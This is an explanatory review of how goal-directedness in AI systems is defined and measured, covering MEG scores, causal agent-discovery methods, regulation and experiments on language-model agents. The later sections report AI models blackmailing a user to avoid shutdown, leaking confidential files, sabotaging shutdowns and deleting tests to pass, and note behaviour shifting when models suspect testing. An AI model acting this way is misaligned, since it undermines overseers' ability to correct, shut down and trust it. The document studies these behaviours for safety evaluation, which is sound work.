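Here *m* is a decision rule from the third step, *a* is the action the system takes, *o* is what it has observed, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average when the system follows its own decision rule. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 when a prediction gives probability 1 to what happens, and falls as that probability decreases.

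When there is only one decision, the rules from the third step all have the same form:

*m(a | o) = exp(β × u(a, o)) ÷ sum over all actions b of exp(β × u(b, o))*

In this formula, *u(a, o)* is the expected utility of an action and β is a "rationality parameter". If β is 0, the rule selects actions at random, and as β grows, it selects the best action more often.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A rule that gives this move a probability of *q* has an average score of 0.8 × ln *q* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *q*). The average is highest when *q* is also 0.8 (a β of ln 2), where it equals 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609), or −0.50. A random guess scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. The difference of 0.19 nats (a unit of information) is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, because the best rule predicts it perfectly, and a mouse that chooses at random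 has a MEG of 0.

These figures match the paper's. MacDermott and colleagues give the best rule for the 80% mouse an expected utility of 0.8, but with payoffs of +1 and −1 it should be 0.6. The error does not affect the score, which depends only on the probabilities.

The score measures how much evidence each run gives for a goal-directed rule over pure chance. A single run of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gives very little. After 20 runs, 16 of them towards the cheese, the evidence adds up to about 3.9 nats, or odds of 47 to 1 for the goal-directed rule.

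MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of MEG:

- Multiplying every utility by the same number (other than zero), or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the score.
- The score is never below 0, which is what a random rule gets. It reaches its maximum, the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, if the system always takes the only best action.
- The score is 0 for any outcome that the system cannot affect.
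- If a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, when the observer considers every possible utility function for each.

Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, though they mention that a minus sign could mark the difference, which a safety inspector would want. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so scores for a two-way choice and a long project are not directly comparable.

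The last property means that testers don't have to wait for a distant goal to be achieved, because an agent working towards a goal for next week must also be working towards one for tomorrow. But it also limits what testers can learn from the score. If an assistant can get a passenger to Lyon only by booking a certain train, a high score for booking that train doesn't show whether the booking is a subgoal or a final goal.

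### Unknown goals and wide goals

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which one. For instance, a recommender system might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore search through a class of utility functions and report the highest score.

They tested both versions in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. An agent that always moved optimally scored 37.8 nats for the goal the researchers had set. In a separate experiment, an agent that moved randomly about one time in ten scored only 2.4. The drop is probably due to the model of behaviour in the third step, which assigns a much lower probability to disastrous mistakes than to harmless ones, whereas random moves include steps off the cliff. A low score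 can therefore come from an unusual pattern of errors as well as from weak pursuit of the goal.

The researchers then made the task easier by expanding the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal agent's score for the official goal fell to 16.8 with three squares and was 18.9 with four, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when more decision rules would achieve it. But the score from searching for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its route better than the official one.

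This can mislead anyone using the method to check whether a machine is pursuing its assigned goal. An agent that does exactly what its developer asked, by the quickest route, can appear more strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one it was given. A tester who reported only the best-scoring goal might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has the wrong goal.

The choice of outcomes to measure matters just as much. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score when scored on its own actions, because one of the functions rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. For a coding agent, a better target would be something the text affects, such as whether the tests pass. Testers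 must also be able to run different decision rules in the agent's environment. The calculation may be too slow for large environments, and MacDermott and colleagues tried only small ones.

### A missing cheese and a finer description

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition with variations on the mouse example. In the first, the maze has no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random seems just as directed towards cheese as one that searches for it. They conclude that, without qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

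The formula avoids this result. If nothing the mouse does changes its utility, every rule from the third step is the same random choice, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof of this but point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score. They are right, but this only means that an empty maze provides no evidence either way. A mouse that searches every corner may well want cheese, and a tester could find out by putting some in the maze. A mouse too weak to reach the cheese would also score 0, however much it wanted the cheese, so some researchers measure ability separately from willingness.

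In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If only the final position counts, the mouse scores 0. If the modeller also assigns value to arriving late, one direction may be better than the other, and the mouse can score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the modeller describes the situation. But the modeller has to write that description down, so anyone who disagrees can see what to change.

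Their objection that any behaviour also fits more specific goals is harder to answer. MEG can at least compare two versions of a goal that somebody has thought of. Suppose each run offers cheese on one side only, cheddar in half the runs and brie in the other half. The mouse always goes to the cheddar but chooses a side at random when the cheese is brie. It therefore goes to the cheese in 75% of runs, which gives "any cheese" a score of 0.13. For "cheddar", the best rule predicts the cheddar runs perfectly and the brie runs no better than chance, so the score is 0.35. If the tester had only ever offered cheddar, both descriptions would have scored 0.69 and there would have been no way to tell which was right.

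Bennett's discussion of animal minds suggests how to choose the runs. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or might only want them to climb a tree. To support the first description, a researcher needs cases in which the call would lead the others to do something other than climb a tree that also makes sense when a leopard is near. This method doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, and Bennett accepts that some goals may have no precise content.

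### A second mouse

MEG treats one agent as the decision-maker and everything else as its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each able to smell the cheese and react to the other. Each mouse's choice then depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's mathematics does not allow. A mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be making a similar calculation. Game theory can handle such situations, but only with strong assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

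A tester could avoid the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. The tester could also fix the second mouse's decision rule and treat that mouse as part of the maze. The first mouse then has an ordinary score, but the score applies only with that particular rival. With a more cunning rival, the first mouse's behaviour and score might both change.

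This is a serious limitation for language-model agents that bargain or work in teams. A buying agent that gets low prices from one seller's agent may do badly against another, even though its program hasn't changed. Testing it against several typical sellers would be more useful than giving it a single score. This is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's proposal to simulate many agents in realistic settings and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what goals any of them has.

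### Whether the property is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these objections that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that every system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call this principle part of a reference frame and regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

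MEG excludes some of the empty descriptions. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is compatible with any behaviour, because no action would be a mistake, but it predicts nothing and so scores 0. The broken thermostat gets a high score only if the observer measures the thermostat's own output. It scores 0 for the warmth of the room if that output doesn't affect the heating.

The result still depends on the candidate goal, the outcomes measured and the model of the environment. But two testers who agree on all three should get the same score, so the result is not a matter of taste. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures relative to the road. Clark (2026) argues much the same in *The Veto Variable*, saying that the measure makes a hidden interpretation explicit. This is also close to Dennett's view that observers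 choose a stance but not how well it works.

Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, so the disagreement is smaller than their conclusion suggests. A regulator could use MEG to test whether "pass the tests" predicts a coding agent's behaviour better than "meet the specification", but not to find out what the agent wants without candidate goals to compare. The same limit applies to the "implicit objectives" that the European Commission expects observers to deduce from behaviour, since two observers with different lists of candidates could deduce different objectives.

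It is also hard to infer a system's goal by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, probably because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend combining this evidence with tests of behaviour.

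### Predictions outside the test

The greatest practical weakness of these scores is that they cover only the situations where testers observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behaviour only because it happens to coincide with the system's real goal during the test.

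An observer who knows a system's goal for certain may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to improve patients' health. It has correctly learned how well each treatment works among its present patients, some of whom have high blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI's past choices and their results are consistent both with beliefs that favour the first treatment for these patients and with beliefs that favour the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect the second treatment to do anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first.

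Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out an action in such a case. Roughly, the new condition must already have been common in the observed data. More records of the same kind of patient would not help, but the doctors could simulate patients with fixed blood pressure and see which treatment the AI chooses.

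## Inferring a goal from how a system responds to change

Several accounts of goal pursuit rely on experiments like the doctors' test with simulated patients. A tester changes something, such as the position of a target or the effect of an action, and checks whether the system adjusts its behaviour to reach the same goal. These experiments can expose coincidences that a prediction-based score would miss.

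### Feedback from a target

In the 1940s many scientists distrusted the concept of purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to defend it by defining purpose in terms of behaviour, in the same way for animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

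The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. It rejects the view that all machines have purposes. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards a final condition. A soldier can aim a gun or fire it at random, so the goal belongs to the soldier. However, a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

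Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this definition was vague, and made it more precise with the idea of negative feedback. In a system with negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour. A torpedo pointing to the left of a ship steers right, and steers less as the gap closes. A snake striking at a frog, by contrast, moves too fast for signals from its eyes to correct the strike. The paper is not quite consistent about the snake, since it suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback but then allows for purposeful behaviour without it. Rosenblueth and colleagues probably meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike, even if none arrives during it.

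This suggests testing a system by moving its target after the system has started to act. The torpedo turns to follow the target, whereas the snake continues its strike and misses.

A system can pursue a target in this sense and never reach it, so a test that counted only successes would miss its purpose. If a machine that follows a light turns too far, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, and it may then swing further each time until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

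### Optimising systems

The feedback account treats a machine and its target as separate, while Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, treats them as one physical system. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of end states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result after such a change. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. With the step size in the essay, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of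 100 leads to larger and larger numbers.

A team building a house is another optimising system. If a stranger removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

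The researcher Daniel Filan had proposed a bottle cap as a hard case for definitions of optimisation, because it keeps water molecules in an arrangement that would be very unlikely by chance. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so there are no fewer end states than starting states, and because a drop that escapes does not go back in.

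A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as goal-directed, but only weakly. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier across the slope. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a change to a single memory cell might disable the robot or make it push the ball uphill. Flint calls the ease of changing a system's target *retargetability*. It is high for the robot and very low for the ball. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells.

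The tree example also shows why Flint avoids asking which part of a system does the optimising. A tree cut down at the base can grow a new trunk, but it can't be divided into a machine that optimises and a target that it acts on. This approach is sensible for studying trees but awkward for regulators, who need to know which product to inspect.

A review published with the essay makes the stronger objection that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If learning doesn't matter, bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, although they need very different safeguards from AI. Flint could reply that robustness comes in degrees, but a spreading epidemic is robust too.

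### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its decision rule if its actions affected the world differently. To separate accident from purpose, the paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

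Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70*

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances then swap, and a mouse that understands the ice should aim left in order to slide right.

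In a causal diagram of this situation, arrows show that the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* to each of these three ordinary variables, describing how its value comes about. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for the reward is how often the cheese lies on each side. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. Here they run from the other two mechanisms to the decision rule, because the mouse's rule depends on the consequences of its choices.

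The detection procedure finds these arrows by experiment:

1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. Check whether each thing the system responds to is an end or only a means. For example, hand out cheese at random wherever the mouse stands. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.
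3. Check that the system responds because of the consequences. Put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If its decision rule no longer responds to where the cheese is, it had been responding for the sake of the cheese.
4. Label as a decision any variable whose mechanism still responds in the right way after these checks, and label what it responds to as its goal. Decisions and goals that such responses connect belong to one agent.

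The second step is a way to tell a subgoal from a final goal. A high score for predicting behaviour is not enough to distinguish them. The step resembles the travel assistant test, in which a friend's lift to Lyon made the train seat useless.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that the agents always act optimally and know about every change, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. No real machine fully meets these conditions. The procedure can also mistake two agents for one when they have exactly the same goal, as a robot and the person it helps might.

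In an online discussion of *Discovering agents*, one of its authors accepted that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. The author thought the main value was that the experiment is possible in principle, which forces people to state their assumptions. That is a fair defence of a theory, but an inspector would have to rely on a few well-chosen changes.

MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure is based on prediction, object that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes the mechanism variables, even though the situation is the same without them. They also object that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. In an earlier article, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggested grading the response instead, by how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how many kinds of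 change it can handle.

### Counting the builder

If someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat connected to it does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

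They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process counts as part of an agent because it would produce a different decision rule in a different environment. The finished program usually doesn't count by itself, because its decision rule no longer changes. They regard this as an insight, since much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever made it. In the online discussion, the author applied the same reasoning to a spinal reflex, which evolution would have shaped differently in a different world. The author used the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without help from the process that made them.

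Including a system's builder in the analysis can change a judgement about its safety. Suppose a site recommends videos using a model's predictions of each user's clicks, rather than the actual clicks. Earlier researchers had argued that this design gives the recommender no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model was made. If engineers trained it on past clicks, a change in how videos affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues count as goal-directed influence, and an inspector who looked only at the finished recommender could miss it.

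### The thermostat, the invoice program and the coding agent

All three accounts lead to experiments that a tester could run on ordinary machines. The table gives one change for each, with the response expected from the machine's design.

| Machine | Feedback: change the signal about the goal | Optimising system: disturb the work | Adaptation: change what an action does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Warm its sensor with a lamp. The heating stops, although the room is cold. | Open a window. The heating runs for longer and the room warms up again. | Make the heater cool the room. The thermostat keeps calling for heat and the room gets colder. |
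| Invoice program | Mark a filed invoice as misfiled. The program ignores the mark. | Move a filed invoice to the wrong folder. It stays there. | Make the "move" command use the next folder along. The program misfiles every invoice. |
| Coding agent | Report that a passing test has failed. The agent keeps looking for a fault. | Undo one of its repairs before it finishes. The agent runs the tests and repairs the code again. | Make the tests run a second copy of the code. The agent notices that its edits have no effect and finds the other copy. |

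The thermostat passes the first two tests but fails the third. After the heater is changed, each drop in temperature leads to more cooling, so the thermostat's negative feedback becomes positive feedback. It would pass only if the tester counted the engineers who would have reversed the switch.

The invoice program fails all three tests if its goal is to have every invoice in the right folder, but it does better if its goal is an empty inbox. It checks the inbox after filing each invoice, and if someone adds ten more while it is running, it files those too before it stops. This makes it a weak optimising system for emptying the inbox, even if it puts every invoice in the wrong folder. Its persistence does not show that it is trying to file invoices correctly. On the third test, a programmer who learned about the altered command would rewrite the program, so counting the programmer as part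 of the system also changes the result.

The coding agent should pass all three tests on most projects, though a weak model might keep editing the wrong copy of the code. It is also extremely retargetable, because a developer can give it a different goal by changing one sentence of its instructions. However, it no longer repairs anything once it sends its final message, so if a colleague undoes the fix an hour later, the code's tests will keep failing. Flint suggests allowing for such limits by stating a time up to which a system tends towards its end states.

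None of these results shows whether the agent's goal is to pass the tests or to produce a working program. The second step of the detection procedure could help distinguish these goals. The tester makes the tests useless as a sign of whether the program works, ensures that the agent has this information, and then changes what the tests require. An agent whose goal is a working program should ignore the new requirements, while one whose goal is to pass the tests should adapt to them. *ImpossibleBench* comes close to this experiment by making the tests contradict the specification.

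Whether the coding agent passes the third test depends on what the tester counts as its decision rule. The language model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while it works, so in one sense its rule is as fixed as the thermostat's. But the model can learn from text in its prompt, including the results of its last edit. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a decision rule from a single decision by imagining repeated trials, where the mouse can change its rule only between trials. The agent adapts from trial to trial if each trial is one edit followed by one run of the code's tests. If a trial is a whole session, the agent may not adapt, because it remembers nothing from the previous session unless it saved notes.

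### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices of this sort. They start from a common account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. An observer has to make a separate choice before judging each condition, and together these choices make up a *reference frame*:

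- *The boundary.* A stick can be part of the person who uses it or part of the surroundings. A coding agent might be only the model, or also the loop, the tools and the developer who approves its edits.
- *The source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own fall, but establishing this requires a causal diagram, and someone has to choose its variables.
- *The goal.* The observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals, such as a rock's goal of being a rock.
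- *Adaptation.* A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change in the rule counts.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, and illustrate this with a thermometer. If a diagram includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the reading, the thermometer becomes the goal.

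All three labels make sense because each diagram is for answering a different question. The example therefore supports the claim that agency depends on a frame, but not the further claim by Abel and colleagues that the choice of frame is arbitrary. For instance, a frame that leaves out the blueprint is a poor one for somebody who wants to know whom to blame for a faulty thermometer. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a good frame.

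Some researchers hope to identify agency without relying on an observer's stance. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for it in laws that belong to the system itself at a coarse level of description. An inspector would presumably still have to choose the level of description.

### Fixing the frame by rule

Regulators need a frame that suits the harm they want to prevent and that every tester applies in the same way, even if it isn't correct for every purpose. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) follows this approach in theoretical work. It states what counts as outside the system and over what period to measure its effects, among other choices, and compares systems only when those choices match.

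Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to require standard tests of agency before release, similar to crash tests for cars, and to set limits for each field of use. The tests would measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose measuring these properties from the model's internal activity, which they think would be harder for an agent to fake than its outputs. The method is untested, and it would give an incomplete picture of an agent because the same model could be more or less persistent with different tools and instructions.

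A rule for coding agents would have to specify at least four things. It could define the system as the model, its loop, its tools and its standing instructions, as the provider supplies them. It could require testers to vary the starting point, the signals about the goal and the effects of the main actions. It could name the goals to check for, such as passing the tests and meeting the specification. It could also define a trial as one edit and its result, so that learning within a session counts as adaptation.

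The boundary of the system needs the most care. If it always included the builder, even a thermostat would count as an agent, and the classification would be useless. If it never included the builder, a company could retrain its recommender on new clicks every night and still have it tested as a fixed program. A reasonable compromise would include any process that keeps changing the product after release without a person approving each change. This would cover the nightly retraining but not the engineers who designed the thermostat.

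The European Commission's draft rule on linked systems and the UN text on autonomous weapons already set boundaries for a similar reason, though not to test for goal-directedness.

A provider could easily evade a fixed list of changes by training its agent to respond well only to those changes. Regulators could publish the kinds of change they will make but keep the specific changes secret. Different laboratories would then need to use changes of similar difficulty, or the same agent might pass in one and fail in another.

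## Experiments on whether language models pursue goals

Language-model agents often behave as though they have goals, but a goal can come from the user's request, from the model's training or from a story that the prompt suggests. Experimental results fall into three groups, according to what the apparent goal is for:

- *Persistence at an assigned task.* The model keeps working towards what someone asked for, as a coding agent does when it tries a second repair. It may persist past a limit, for instance by deleting a test.
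- *A self-adopted subgoal.* The model takes on a goal that nobody mentioned because it helps with the assigned one. An agent that blocks a shutdown in order to finish a calculation has done this.
- *An independent goal.* The model works towards something that serves no assignment, such as staying in operation after its work is done.

The EU's code of practice lists "goal-pursuing" as a propensity but doesn't specify which of these the term refers to. A sceptic could also attribute any of them to the prompt. If the prompt reads like the start of a story about a scheming machine, the model may simply play that character.

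### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that does a job badly may lack the ability or may not be using it. Measures based on success or predictability, such as MEG, mix the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by first testing each ability on its own and then checking how much of it the model uses in a larger task. Their score is

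*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)*

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, a model that fully used its measuring skill would average 17 cm, and the model being tested averages 16.6 cm. It achieves 1.6 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random, so its score is 0.8. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

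The experiments use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, with three, four or five blocks in each run.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
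| Plan and execute | Build the two equal towers, despite moves that go wrong and irrelevant text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Build the two equal towers from blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduces the error. For an 8 cm block, it falls from about 0.8 cm with one reading to about 0.4 cm with four. To test how well a model measures, the researchers asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks a model with errors of that size would choose for the tower.

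The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None clearly made full use of its abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block in the experiment, and it then built a poor pair of towers.

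Conversation length does not fully explain the result. Models often do worse as a conversation grows longer, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test where a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Prompts did make some difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its full ability.

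These results concern persistence at an assigned task, not independent goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once might be weakly pursuing a tall tower or strongly pursuing a quick finish. The method also assumes that models try hard on the small subtasks. If a model is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which mostly affected the smaller models.

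All eight models are well over a year old, and the study excluded models that reason at length before answering because they tended to invent the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about today's coding agents. The method could still be useful for them if testers can divide a programming job into parts and test each part separately.

### Reading a model's map of a maze

An agent that pursues its goal well can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a complete text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made about 3,000 journeys on grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

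In open grids, every move the model made was on a shortest route to the goal, but in the most maze-like grids only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the results, so the model was responding to the goal's position and not just to a familiar layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the route with a useless key 67% of the time.

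Removing the door is a simple version of the test for whether something is a means or an end. In 83% of runs the model left the useless key alone, so in those runs the key had been only a subgoal. The model had barely adopted that subgoal on its own, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. For the other runs, Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. Such a habit comes from training and doesn't serve any assigned task, but calling it an independent goal would be an overstatement.

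The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from that activity what was in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was much worse at finding walls. The model seems to have a rough map of the grid that preserves mainly what is most relevant to its task.

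Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map and not from weak pursuit of the goal. Some of these matches will be luck, however, because two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route in an open grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%), which would be odd if the decoded map were exactly what the model believed. The researchers think the probe loses information when its output is reduced to one square for the agent and one for the goal.

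A second probe tested for plans. It identified the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for a random guess. The probe was better at identifying longer sequences before reasoning, when it got the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to replace a vague plan for the route with a definite next step.

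These results do not show that the maps and plans cause the moves. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in one layer at the places the probes had read, the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at certain other points in the text. An inspector who relied on a probe could therefore be reading a by-product of the model's decision.

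Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, earlier tried to detect goal-directedness from internal activity. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to plan further ahead than one rewarded everywhere. To imitate this difference, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on one randomly chosen piece of each text, on ten pieces or on all of them. A classifier trained on the internal activity of some copies could identify, on a different set of problems, which copies had received sparse feedback, and it placed the ten-piece copies between the other two groups. This preliminary result shows that the classifier can recognise how a model was trained. The experiment did not test whether sparse feedback on mathematics problems made the model any more goal-directed.

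### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence for goals that nobody assigned comes from an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from several companies played an agent in a fictional business. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that in some scenarios models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In another scenario, the agent could pass confidential files to a competitor.

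An agent that uses blackmail to prevent its shutdown could be pursuing a subgoal it adopted to complete its task, or an independent goal. An agent with a job to finish has a reason to keep running, whatever the job is. If its replacement would do the same job equally well, that reason disappears, and an agent that still resisted would seem to value its own survival. A tester therefore has to vary both the threat to the agent and the threat to its assignment.

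The sceptical reading is especially strong here because a prompt that combines a threatened shutdown with material for blackmail resembles the plot of a thriller, and the model may be continuing the story as expected. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) lists this kind of role-play among the problems with earlier safety tests. It also notes that the models in the 2025 experiment behaved differently depending on how strongly they were led to think they were being tested. Some studies had found that models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving simple mathematics problems, but a later analysis traced much of this to unclear instructions about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

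*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios in June 2026 with models from several companies. All of the models refused to pass on the files. The blackmail scenario mostly produced refusals or hedges, many of which were cut off by a length limit when they were apparently about to refuse. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. Developers have had a year to train their models against the published ones, so the refusals do not show that the underlying tendency has gone.

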